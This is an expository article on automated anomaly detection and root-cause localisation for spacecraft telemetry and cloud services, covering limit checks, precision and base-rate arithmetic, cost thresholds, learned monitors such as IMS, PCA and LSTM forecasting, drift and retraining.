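# Automated fault detection and root-cause localisation in spacecraft telemetry and cloud operations

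## Telemetry, alarms and the arithmetic of rare faults

Automated fault detection uses software to monitor the measurements a machine sends about itself and warn people when something may have gone wrong. Root-cause localisation then identifies the component where the failure began. Spacecraft operators need both, as do the engineers who run cloud services, the networked computer systems behind web shops, mail and banking. In both fields, machines send far more data than people can read. In computing, the practice is called AIOps, short for artificial intelligence for IT operations. The research firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016, according to Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on the use of language models in this work.

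A monitor is a program that reads such data and raises alarms. Much of the trouble with monitors arises because faults are rare.

### What the machines send and who reads it

Telemetry means the measurements and status messages that a spacecraft or computer system sends about itself. A single stream, such as a battery voltage or a server's error rate, is called a channel.

On Mars, operators can observe their vehicle only through telemetry. Carsten (2024), in *Flight Software Case Study*, divides it into event reports, routine engineering values and data products, which are files that can contain almost anything, such as images or detailed records of a motor's movement. Sabzehi and Rollins (2024), in *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, count 28 signals from the driving system alone on NASA's Curiosity rover, each read eight times a second: current, voltage and turning rate for each of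 six wheel motors, acceleration and rotation in three directions, and four angles in the suspension. After each transmission, a downlink operator on Earth has little time to review the engineering data and judge the rover's health, its power and whether the previous day's plan worked.

A satellite can have thousands of telemetry channels, for temperature, radiation, power, instruments and onboard computing. Flight control engineers cannot look at all of them every day, and the number of channels keeps growing. In *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection*, an account of work at the European Space Agency (ESA), Martínez Heras and Donati (2014) write that engineers would notice all new behaviour if they could check every channel daily.

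Cloud telemetry comes in three main kinds. Metrics are numbers over time, such as processor load, memory use or network delay. Logs are timestamped messages about events, including errors. Traces record the calls between services triggered by a single user request. A large system may have thousands of metrics, each updated every second. The person reading this telemetry is usually the on-call engineer, who is responsible for responding to problems during a shift and may also have written complaints from users.

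### Detection, localisation and repair

Suppose a web shop's payment page becomes slow because a database has run out of disk space. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, probably from the page's response times. Localisation means identifying the database as the cause, and repair means freeing disk space. Zhang and colleagues divide AIOps into the same three stages, each building on the one before. A monitor can detect the fault and still lead the engineer to suspect the payment page, because the symptoms appear there. Carsten similarly warns developers of rover flight software that they may put significant effort into a problem only to find that the cause is in somebody else's code.

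In this example, the full disk is a fault, a wrong state in a component, and the slow page is an anomaly. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025), in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a change in telemetry that is atypical, rare, unplanned and unwanted. An anomaly does not always reveal a fault, since a solar flare can disturb the readings of a healthy satellite. They keep a separate category for rare nominal events, which are just as unusual but planned or expected, such as a manoeuvre, an eclipse or a calibration. Many of these follow from a telecommand, an instruction that operators send to the spacecraft. Without the mission plan and the record of commands, a monitor often cannot distinguish a rare nominal event from an anomaly. ESA's engineers would tolerate a false alarm the first time a given kind of event occurred, but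 not after that.

How people can respond to an alarm depends heavily on where the machine is. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical Martian day for Curiosity. The team sends commands in one morning session, and the rover returns data through orbiting spacecraft in three to five further sessions. Some of that data arrives too late for the next planning shift. A wheel failure that starts at noon may therefore go unnoticed for hours, and the earliest response is usually the next morning's commands. When the Martian and terrestrial days are badly out of step, the team can lose another day. Nobody can replace a part, and for a difficult problem the engineers send diagnostic tests and wait for the results, sometimes over many planning cycles. Meanwhile the spacecraft may put itself into safe mode, a minimal state meant to preserve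 it, which can slow the radio link just when the operators want more data.

An on-call engineer for a cloud service has current data and direct access. If a new software release caused the trouble, the engineer can roll the service back to the previous version. But a cloud service may change daily, and each change can alter what normal telemetry looks like. Zhang and colleagues report that even minor changes to a system can make a learned monitor perform much worse. A spacecraft also changes as its parts age and the mission enters new phases, but its designers do not replace large parts of it in a day.

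A cloud engineer who responds to a false alarm loses some sleep or an hour's work, but a rover team that stops driving to investigate one uses up part of the vehicle's life that could have gone to science.

### Fixed-limit alarms

The oldest common form of monitor compares each reading with a fixed lower and upper limit. If a battery temperature should stay between 0 and 30 degrees, a reading of 31 raises an alarm. Space engineers call this an out-of-limits check. Control centres often set two pairs of limits, one inside the other. Crossing an inner, soft limit produces a warning, and crossing an outer, hard limit produces an error that somebody must attend to. Engineers can also give a channel different limits for different situations, such as when an instrument is on or off. After an alarm, an engineer inspects the channel, decides whether the reading is a real anomaly and chooses a response,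 such as running a prepared procedure.

Limit checks take little computation, apply to almost any measurement, and raise alarms that are easy to understand. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) give these as the reasons limits remained the most widely used method in aerospace despite decades of alternatives. The ESA engineers still relied on them in 2025, along with some predefined patterns. In *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Fuertes, Picart and colleagues describe the practice at the French space agency CNES, which includes automatic limit checks on a set of critical channels after each reception of telemetry and a monthly review.

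Alarm limits also have well-known weaknesses. Engineers set them only for the channels they think they will need, so the others have no alarm. Someone has to revise the limits as the spacecraft ages. Some alarms are certain to be pointless. In an example from Martínez Heras and Donati, a receiver setting leaves its limits whenever a ground station gains or loses a satellite's signal, so engineers get two expected alarms on every pass.

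More seriously, a fault can develop while every reading stays within its limits. In 2009 a thermostat on XMM-Newton, ESA's X-ray observatory, began to fail. From mid-May the temperature at which it opened drifted downwards, and by mid-July it was switching back and forth within a narrow band. The temperature then fell to almost 22 degrees, still within limits, and no one noticed. An alarm went off only on 13 July, when the temperature reached 21.25 degrees, about two months after the first signs.

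That thermostat shows both main types of anomaly. A point anomaly is a value that is unusual in any circumstances, like the 21.25 degrees. A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary at another time but is wrong given what came before it or what the machine is doing, like the temperatures of the preceding weeks. Some authors add a third type, the collective anomaly, which is a sequence that is odd as a whole although each of its values is ordinary. The narrowing band would fit this definition. Hundman and colleagues class collective anomalies as contextual, because detecting either type requires a monitor to take account of time.

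In a cloud service, a jump in the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 40% would be a point anomaly. If a shop's traffic at eight in the evening fell to its normal level for four in the morning, that would be a contextual anomaly. A fixed lower limit would have to allow that level because it is normal at night, but in the evening it probably means that customers cannot get in. Hundman and colleagues collected 105 anomalies from incident reports on two NASA missions and classed 43 as contextual. They judged that limits could catch only a small part of those 43.

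### Precision, recall and F0.5

A monitor that learns what is normal can in principle catch contextual anomalies. It can also raise a great many false alarms, so its users need some way to count both kinds of error. Let TP be the number of real anomalies that the monitor flags, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of real anomalies it lets pass. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

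Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A monitor that raises an alarm at every reading has perfect recall, and one that raises an alarm only for the most obvious anomaly of the year probably has perfect precision. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is no help when anomalies are rare, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be correct nearly every time.

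The F0.5 score combines the two and gives precision the greater weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The F0.5 score gives precision more weight than recall. A monitor with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and 90% recall scores 0.55. Kotowski and colleagues chose a version of this score as the main measure for ESA's public test of monitors, after every spacecraft operations engineer they consulted named too many false alarms as the main problem with existing systems.

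All of this depends on what counts as one alarm. The ESA test counts events. An anomaly counts as found if an alarm overlaps it at any moment, because in practice any overlap is enough to make an engineer look. This rule alone would reward a monitor whose alarm stayed on all year, so the ESA test multiplies precision by the share of normal time free of false alarms, which gives a permanent alarm a score of zero.

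### A week of alarms

A day has 1,440 minutes, so a monitor that checks 700 channels every 70 minutes makes 700 × 1,440 / 70 = 14,400 decisions a day, or 100,800 a week. The scale is roughly that of a pilot project for SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture, but the error rates in this example are invented.

Suppose that one of those weekly decisions concerns a real anomaly and the rest concern normal telemetry, and that the monitor flags 80% of real anomalies and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings. In an average week it produces 0.8 true alarms and 0.001 × 100,799, or about 101, false ones. Precision is 0.8 / 101.6, or just under 0.8%, even though the monitor is right about 99.9% of normal readings. The engineers get about 14 false alarms a day and, in four weeks out of five, one real alarm during the week.

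Even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%, because precision here depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. For half of all alarms to be true, false alarms would have to be as rare as true ones, at 0.8 a week. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.8 / 100,799, or about 1 in 126,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per week | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,008 | 0.08% | 0.001 |
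| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 126,000 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 89% | 0.87 |

People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity affects the chance that an alarm is true, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated this effect for software that detects network break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two attacks, each of which left ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 meant that only about 2% of alarms were true. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% were true, or 58% if the software caught only 70% of attacks.

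The SMAP-sized example makes the strong assumptions that checks are independent and that every channel has the same chance of a false alarm at every hour. Without independence, the average would still be 101 false alarms a week, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked, but the timing would change. With independent checks, practically every day would have a false alarm. In a real spacecraft, one manoeuvre can disturb many channels at once, so false alarms arrive in bursts, and an engineer may dismiss a whole burst at a glance. If they came in groups of ten and the monitor showed each group as one alarm, there would be about ten false alarms a week and precision would be around 7%. The example also assumes that a real anomaly appears in only one check. Most would probably show up in several channels or last for several batches, which gives the monitor more chances to catch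 them. These corrections improve the ratio of true to false alarms by a factor of ten or so, but reaching 50% precision would take a factor of more than a hundred.

### When an alarm is worth raising

A monitor with low precision can still be useful, depending on how much harm false alarms and missed faults each do. A smoke detector may be worth having even if 99 of every 100 alarms are false, provided the other one saves the house. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule for weighing these errors, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give a compact derivation.

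Let p be the probability of a fault, given the telemetry. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed fault. Raising an alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

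p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm wastes two hours of an engineer's time and a missed fault loses the equivalent of 2,000 hours, the threshold is 2 / 2,002, or about 0.1%. So it can be right to act as if there were a fault even when there very probably isn't one. Elkan adds that the losses need not be in money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline.

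The derivation assumes that p is accurate, that the costs are the same from case to case, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Ling and Sheng relax the last assumption by subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the error, so that C_miss becomes the difference in cost between missing a fault and catching it. If a part has failed completely and no action can change the outcome, an early alarm saves little, so C_miss is small however expensive the part was.

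An accurate p is harder to get, because many monitors produce only a score for how unusual a reading is. If the scores rank the cases correctly, engineers can test different thresholds on past data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. That requires a reasonable number of past faults, which operators of a reliable spacecraft do not have.

The invented monitor's average alarm has a 0.8% chance of being real, well above the rule's threshold of 0.1%, so on these figures all those false alarms are worth accepting. Accepting them breaks even when a missed fault is 126 times as bad as a false alarm. For a spacecraft, the true ratio could easily be far higher, since a missed fault can end the mission.

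Yet operators ask for precision, partly because the rule weighs each alarm separately, while the people who answer alarms have a fixed number of hours. At two hours each, 101 false alarms a week take about 200 hours, the full working time of five engineers, and a flight control team does not have five to spare. The hundredth alarm of the week does more harm than the first, because by then answering it takes people away from work that the mission needs.

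False alarms do more harm when they make operators distrust the monitor. Hundman and colleagues write that "even a couple false positives" can put users off a new system. Axelsson thought that operators would stop taking alarms seriously well before half of them were false, though the evidence for this came from power stations, paper mills and ships, and there were no such experiments on network security at the time. If engineers open only one alarm in ten, they will see just 8% of anomalies from a monitor that flags 80%. They would see five times as many from a quieter monitor that flags 40%, provided they read all its alarms.

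The remaining reason is that a learned monitor is seldom the only protection. Fixed limits and safe mode catch many gross faults whether or not the monitor flags them. If these safeguards prevent the loss in 95 of every 100 cases, the average loss from a miss by the learned monitor falls from 2,000 hours to 100, the threshold rises to 2 / 102, or about 2%, and an alarm with a 0.8% chance of being real is no longer worth raising. This argument is weakest for slow faults that stay within limits, like the one in the XMM-Newton thermostat. The other safeguards do little against those faults, so the average loss from a miss stays high. They are also the faults for which operators would want a learned monitor.

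## How a monitor learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm

A learned monitor usually has three parts: a model of normal telemetry, a score for how far new telemetry departs from that model, and a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Engineers build the model mainly from normal data because they have too few past faults to learn from. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) calls a method semi-supervised if its training data contain only normal telemetry, and unsupervised if the data are unlabelled and may include anomalies. Few operators have a perfectly clean archive, so *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) leaves anomalies in the benchmark's training data. A monitor trained on these data may learn some of the anomalies as normal.

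### Distance from clusters of past states

The values of several channels at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per channel. Normal points gather in certain regions of that space. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) describes each region as a box, with a lowest and highest value for every channel. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) explains how IMS builds these boxes. The software first rescales the channels so that volts and degrees count equally, and engineers can give extra weight to a critical channel. It then checks each point in the archive against the nearest box. If the point is close enough to the box's centre, the software expands the box to include it. Otherwise, it starts a new box around the point. A new reading's score is its distance from the nearest box, or zero if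 it falls inside one.

Suppose a battery charges in sunlight at 8 to 10 amperes and 20 to 25 degrees, and discharges in shadow at 4 to 6 amperes and 10 to 15 degrees. IMS would represent these two states as two boxes. If the battery charged at 9 amperes and 12 degrees, it would pass every fixed limit because each value is normal on its own, but it would lie outside both boxes, 8 degrees below the sunlight one. IMS also reports each channel's share of the distance, so an engineer would see that the temperature is the unusual value.

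This method is good at catching unusual combinations of values. On the International Space Station's cooling system, IMS flagged a growing bubble of ammonia six days before standard techniques did, according to *A Near-Term Quantum Computing Approach for Hard Computational Problems in Space Exploration* (2012). It is weaker at catching events in an unusual order, because a point inside a box scores zero whatever came before it. Engineers can partly correct this by adding earlier values or rates of change to the list. For the station's gyroscopes, they used nine measured values and four calculated ones, including how fast temperatures and currents were changing.

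A cluster monitor also flags any operation missing from its archive. NASA had no data from the Ares I-X test rocket before it flew in 2009, so it trained IMS on data from the Space Shuttle's similar boosters. The anomalies IMS then reported came from differences in how the two vehicles were operated, and none was a failure. Missing readings are also a problem, because the monitor needs a value for every channel to calculate a distance. Filling a gap with the last known reading can create a combination of values that the machine would never produce.

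Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, tested an even simpler statistical score called ECOD. It measures how extreme each channel's value is compared with its past values, then adds up the results. If only 1 in 1,000 past values were at least as extreme, the channel adds 6.9 to the score (the negative natural logarithm of 0.001). ECOD is fast and needs little tuning, but it treats each channel separately, so the cold charging battery would get a low score.

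### Principal components and autoencoders

Channels on one machine tend to move together. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which past readings varied most and keeps only the first few. The software describes a new reading by its position along those directions, rebuilds all the channels from that short description, and compares the result with the real values. The gap is the reconstruction error. If x_i is the real value of channel i and r_i the rebuilt one, then

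error = √( Σ (x_i − r_i)² )

A large error means the reading does not fit the patterns in the training data. *Pulse Shape Discrimination in CUPID-Mo using Principal Component Analysis* (2020), which applies the method to a physics detector, notes that squaring the differences gives a large local one more weight than noise spread over many points.

Readings from two thermometers on the same pipe rise and fall together. When each is rescaled to average 0 and usually vary by about 1, PCA therefore keeps one direction, in which both values are equal. It reconstructs (1, 1) exactly but reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), an error of about 1.4, although neither temperature is unusual by itself. It also reconstructs (5, 5) exactly, even though a pipe that hot may be in serious trouble. Reconstruction error can miss any fault that preserves the usual relationship between channels, so PCA needs a limit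 check or a distance score beside it.

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes PCA as a linear encoder that compresses the data, followed by a linear decoder that rebuilds them. An autoencoder replaces both with neural networks, which are programs with many numerical weights that training tunes on examples. This lets it learn curved relationships, such as a motor current that climbs steeply only on rough ground. The compressed description has to be smaller than the input, or the network could copy everything, including anomalies.

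Sabzehi and Rollins built an autoencoder for Curiosity that works on four-second windows of driving data, with a new window starting every second. They calculated 18 further signals from the rover's 28 and summarised each of the 46 by seven statistics, such as its mean, maximum and standard deviation. The network compressed the resulting 322 numbers to 143 and then reconstructed them. Each window's score was the sum of the absolute reconstruction errors, and the alarm threshold was the 99.9th percentile of the training scores. About one training window in a thousand exceeded the threshold, which at one window per second amounts to an alarm about every 17 minutes of ordinary driving.

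The choice of inputs strongly affected which events this monitor flagged. In a trial on later drives, every window flagged by the first version stood out for its vertical acceleration, usually because the rover had dropped off a rock. Sabzehi and Rollins removed the 21 acceleration statistics, and the second version flagged lifted wheels and wheel slip. It also flagged planned motor calibrations, which are normal but rare, because its inputs included no record of commands.

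### Forecasting with one network per channel

A forecasting monitor predicts a channel's next value from its recent past and scores the difference between prediction and measurement, which makes it well suited to contextual anomalies. The method Hundman and colleagues published in 2018 became the reference design for spacecraft, and many later systems keep its outline but replace parts.

Each channel had its own network. A single network would have had difficulty predicting so many outputs, and separate networks let an engineer trace an alarm to a channel. Each was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network that processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps in a memory. Training adjusts what the memory keeps and discards.

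An LSTM received the last 250 time steps and predicted one step ahead. Each step contained the channel's own value and a row of zeros in which a 1 marked which spacecraft module a telecommand concerned and whether the command had been sent or received. Each step had 25 numbers for SMAP and 55 for Curiosity. The encoding left out the command's content, so "switch the heater on" and "switch the heater off" could be encoded identically.

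The rest of the method turns predictions into alarms. If y is the measured value and ŷ the predicted one, the error at time t is

e(t) = |y(t) − ŷ(t)|

Even good forecasts miss the exact moment of a sudden but normal change, which produces a brief spike in the error. Hundman and colleagues dampened such spikes with an exponentially weighted average, in which a constant a between 0 and 1 sets how much the newest error counts:

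e_s(t) = a × e(t) + (1 − a) × e_s(t−1)

They then compared the smoothed errors with a threshold set from recent history. For SMAP this history was 2,100 one-minute values, or 35 hours. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors in that history, the candidate thresholds are

ε = μ + zσ

and in their main tests z ran from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5. For each candidate, the software works out how far the mean and the standard deviation would fall if it deleted every error above ε. Call these falls Δμ and Δσ. Let n be the number of errors above ε, and m the number of unbroken runs they form. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of

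(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²)

The numerator is large when a few extreme errors account for much of the variation. The denominator penalises a threshold that flags many values, and especially one that flags many separate runs. The procedure needs no labelled faults and does not assume that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Hundman and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it for every channel.

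Each run above the threshold gets a severity score, in which e_max is the largest smoothed error in the run:

s = (e_max − ε) / (μ + σ)

Finally, pruning removes weak alarms. The software lists the peak error of each run from highest to lowest, then adds the highest error that stayed below the threshold. It calculates the percentage drop from each entry to the next. Runs listed before the last drop larger than a set minimum p remain anomalies, and the software reclassifies the rest as normal. A real anomaly should produce errors well above the channel's usual noise. In tests, pruning removed most of the false alarms and lost few real anomalies.

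### Thresholding and pruning in numbers

An invented history of 2,100 smoothed errors illustrates the procedure. Of these, 2,009 are ordinary, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The rest are a one-minute spike of 4.5, a half-hour run at 5 and an hour-long run at 6. Over the whole history, μ is 1.20 and σ is 0.97.

| z | ε | Errors above ε | Runs | Δμ/μ | Δσ/σ | Quantity to maximise |
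|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.12 | 91 | 3 | 0.168 | 0.794 | 0.962 / 100 = 0.0096 |
| 3.5 | 4.61 | 90 | 2 | 0.166 | 0.779 | 0.946 / 94 = 0.0101 |
| 4.0 | 5.09 | 60 | 1 | 0.117 | 0.459 | 0.576 / 61 = 0.0094 |

A z of 2.5 flags the same errors as 3.0, a z of 4.5 flags the same ones as 4.0, and anything higher flags nothing. The software therefore chooses 3.5. The spike falls below the threshold, and the two longer runs exceed it, with severity scores of 0.64 and 0.18.

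The list for pruning is 6, 5, 4.5, with successive drops of 17% and 10%. With p at 13%, the setting in the main tests, the monitor keeps the hour-long run as an anomaly and reclassifies the half-hour run as normal. With p at 5%, which also gave reasonable results, both would raise alarms. If the half-hour run were a real fault, the monitor would report it only at the lower setting.

Hundman and colleagues added another filter for channels that raised too many alarms. They set a minimum severity based on the channel's history, for instance just above the scores of alarms that engineers had marked as false. They assumed that real anomalies of similar size seldom recur in one channel, so the filter could suppress a low-severity fault that keeps returning.

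The method can miss slow drift, because a forecast from recent values follows a slow change almost perfectly. A temperature that drifts by one degree a week moves about 0.0001 degrees per minute, far too little to show up as a forecast error. A very large anomaly can also hide a smaller one for the next 35 hours by raising μ and σ. When Kotowski and colleagues ran an adapted version on ESA data, it tended to raise alarms before the anomaly had begun, and smoothing strongly magnified this effect. It had particular trouble with one of the two missions, because the telemetry had no clear rhythm and many of its changes came from commands that the network could not predict.

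### Metrics, logs and traces from cloud services

Cloud metrics vary with users' habits, so Monday evening's traffic is best compared with earlier Monday evenings. A monitor can score a new value by taking its distance from the median of the earlier values and dividing by 1.48 times their median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of those values from their median. The factor of 1.48 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation. This score is more robust than counting standard deviations from the mean, because a past outage distorts both the mean and the standard deviation.

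Suppose a shop received 980, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 requests a minute at eight o'clock on four Mondays, and 200 on a fifth, during an outage. On the sixth Monday, it receives 700. The mean of the first five readings is 842 and the standard deviation is 321, so 700 is less than half a standard deviation below the mean and looks normal. The median is 1,000 and the median absolute deviation is 20, which gives 700 an extreme robust score of about −10. On a public holiday, 700 might be normal, but the score would be just as extreme.

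The same approach works when normal values depend more on the operating mode than on the hour. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) sorts an industrial plant's normal data into modes and stores the median and interquartile range for each mode. Setting a minimum for this range keeps the score from becoming extremely large when a channel barely changes.

A monitor must first turn logs into numbers. A log line such as "Connection to 10.0.3.17 timed out after 3000 ms" has fixed words and changing details. A log parser groups similar lines and replaces the details with wildcards, giving the template "Connection to * timed out after * ms". Millions of lines may reduce to a few hundred templates. The monitor counts how often each template appears in a fixed period, such as five minutes, and treats the counts like any other set of channels. A robust score detects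 a surge in time-outs or a routine message that suddenly stops. PCA can detect when the usual relationship between counts breaks, for example when a service opens many more files than it closes. A template that has never appeared before can be enough to raise an alarm.

Counting templates discards much of the information in the log lines. If a time-out rises from 30 to 3,000 milliseconds, the template stays the same. The counts also omit the order of messages. A fault that writes nothing to the log adds nothing to the counts, although messages that normally appear may go missing. After a software release, reworded messages become new templates, so a monitor may raise an alarm over a corrected spelling mistake.

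A monitor can use traces to track the duration and outcome of each kind of call between services. Averages can hide slow calls. If 98% of calls take 100 milliseconds and 2% take five seconds, the median is still 100 milliseconds and the mean is only 198. The 99th percentile is five seconds, so monitors usually track high percentiles too. How much a rise in the error rate means depends on traffic. At 20,000 calls a minute and a usual error rate of 0.1%, about 20 errors are normal, plus or minus 4 or 5, so 45 are strong evidence of a fault. At 50 calls a minute, a single error raises the rate to 2%, twenty times the usual level, but is weak evidence of a fault. A call's duration also includes time spent waiting for other services, so one slow database can raise alarms in every service that depends on it.

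### What newer designs change

Forecasting each channel separately ignores the connections between channels, as Hundman and colleagues acknowledged. Graph networks are designed to include those connections. In one design from Nguyen and colleagues, each channel is a node, and two channels are linked if their correlation in the training data is above 0.8 or below -0.8. Each layer combines a channel's recent values with those of its neighbours. A graph attention network also learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so the weights can change with the situation. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the attention network did far better with all of one mission's channels than with only six of them, which fits the idea that it uses relationships between channels.

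Those networks are supervised, meaning they learn from telemetry in which experts have marked the anomalies. A new spacecraft has no such telemetry, and an older one may never have had the fault the monitor needs to detect. *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) instead adapts pretrained graph models.

Another line of work changes the threshold. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, take the highest 2% of scores in a calibration period and fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceed a starting level u. The curve has a scale b and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means that extreme scores are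 less rare. If a share q of all scores lies above u, and operators want only a share α above the final threshold T, then

T = u + (b/ξ) × [(q/α)^ξ − 1]

or T = u + b × ln(q/α) when ξ is close to zero. Alcarria and colleagues set α at 1%, which with ξ near zero puts T only 0.69b above u. They warn that α is a target and does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. To reduce repeated alarms, they merge any that are less than six hours apart.

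In principle the formula extends to much rarer events, but T then depends heavily on ξ. For a target of one score in a million, T is 9.9b above u if ξ is zero and 31b above u if ξ is 0.2. A month of telemetry may not be enough to distinguish these two values of ξ.

Alcarria and colleagues also retrain every month, using only the previous month's data, so monitoring can begin in a mission's second month. They use different detectors for ESA's two test missions. For the steadier one, an LSTM autoencoder compresses sequences of 64 time steps into 16 dimensions. For the other, which has more distinct operating modes, they apply PCA, then score each reading by its distance from the nearest cluster and by how sparse its surroundings are. They chose the detectors using each mission's complete record, which operators would not have at the start, but they suggest that a warm-up period could serve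 instead.

Developers train time-series foundation models on large collections of unrelated series so that operators don't have to train a new model for each spacecraft or service. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), TimesFM was trained on about 100 billion data points, and Chronos converts values into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them with a language-model architecture. A monitor can use either model unchanged, with the forecast error as the anomaly score.

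This is attractive for a new machine with no history, but a model that forecasts well may not detect anomalies well. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that forecast error peaked reliably at the edges of anomalies, and concluded that such a model is better suited to finding the points where behaviour changes. This is probably because an anomaly that lasts a while becomes part of the recent data from which the model forecasts.

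Many of these models also shift and stretch each input to a standard range, so an error rate steady at 40% can look the same as one steady at 0.1%. *TelecomTS* (2025) found that many anomalies in service monitoring show up in the absolute values and become ambiguous after such rescaling. Some newer models accept examples along with the data. *Anlu* (2026) describes one of these, iAmTime. During training, the patterns that counted as anomalous varied, and the examples showed the model which ones to look for. Spacecraft operators might be able to use examples to mark a manoeuvre as normal without retraining the model.

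Older kinds of feature are still in use. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) combines several detectors that use summary statistics and shapelets, which are short characteristic shapes in a series.

Other researchers are making monitors small enough to run on the spacecraft, where they could respond without waiting for contact with Earth. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) kept the dynamic threshold of Hundman and colleagues but replaced the LSTM with a convolutional network, which scans a series with short learned filters. They tried more than 50 configurations and chose one that balanced accuracy against computing effort. It cut memory use from 2,043 to 59 kilobytes, about 0.4% of the memory available on a typical CubeSat (a small standardised satellite).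 It also cut multiplications per run by more than 99%, but missed more anomalies. They tested it on recorded telemetry from six channels. An onboard monitor would have to handle more than that, on hardware that nobody can upgrade after launch.

### Drift and retraining

Drift is the change in normal behaviour that comes with ageing parts, new mission phases and software releases. A monitor trained before such a change raises false alarms about healthy equipment. Retraining on recent data fixes that, but the recent data may contain a fault, which the monitor could then learn as normal.

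Suppose a bearing is wearing out and its temperature climbs by half a degree a month, with no noise or seasonal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the temperature is 3 degrees above the average of its training data. If engineers train the monitor once, on the first month, the alarm comes about six months later. If they retrain it every month on the previous month's data, the temperature is never more than 0.75 degrees above the training average, so the monitor raises no alarm even after two years, when the bearing is 12 degrees hotter.

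The design of Alcarria and colleagues is open to this problem, although they do not discuss it. They remove outliers before each training run, which should get rid of sudden faults, but a slow fault hardly stands out within one month. They also let the threshold change by no more than 5% from month to month, so a single bad month cannot loosen it much. But they retrain the model from scratch each month, and if it learns to reconstruct the worn bearing's readings, the scores stay too low to cross the threshold. The SMAP pilot retrained its networks every three days, so a fault could enter the training data within the week. A monitor retrained monthly on the XMM-Newton thermostat would have compared July's readings with June's, when the drift was already under way, though it might still have caught the abrupt changes near the end.

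Retraining less often reduces missed faults but causes more false alarms. A monitor that was never retrained would have caught the bearing fault, but it would also raise alarms about every harmless effect of age. Telemetry alone may not distinguish faults from harmless changes, so someone has to know which changes were expected. A slow rise in temperature, for example, can come from wear, a change of season or a new operating plan.

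Engineers can therefore retrain a model when they know the system has changed. NASA's controllers updated the station's cooling models when new modules, experiments or a larger crew had changed the system, and the IMS tools let them remove faulty periods from the training data first. Engineers can also keep an old model running beside the new one. If the old model's score climbs for months while the new one's stays flat, the machine has changed gradually, and an engineer can look for the reason. Running both takes little extra computing, but the old model will still raise some of the alarms that retraining was meant to remove.

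Cloud teams have less time for such comparisons, because a model from three months ago may describe software that no longer exists. They can compare a new release with the previous version while both are handling live traffic, which reveals a sudden slowdown. If each weekly release made calls 1% slower, it would probably pass this comparison every time, but after a year calls would take about two-thirds longer. A fixed limit on response time would catch that, unless someone had raised the limit in the meantime.

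## How software traces an alarm to its cause

An alarm identifies an abnormal channel, but the component that channel monitors may be healthy. Components depend on one another for power, data and replies, so one fault can disturb many channels, and the largest disturbance may be several components away from the fault.

On a spacecraft, faults spread along power lines and data buses, the shared cables that carry messages between devices. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives an example from Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998. The motors that pointed its engine and those that turned its solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same electronics board. A fault in that board could make both sets of motors stop responding, and the telemetry would look like two separate failures.

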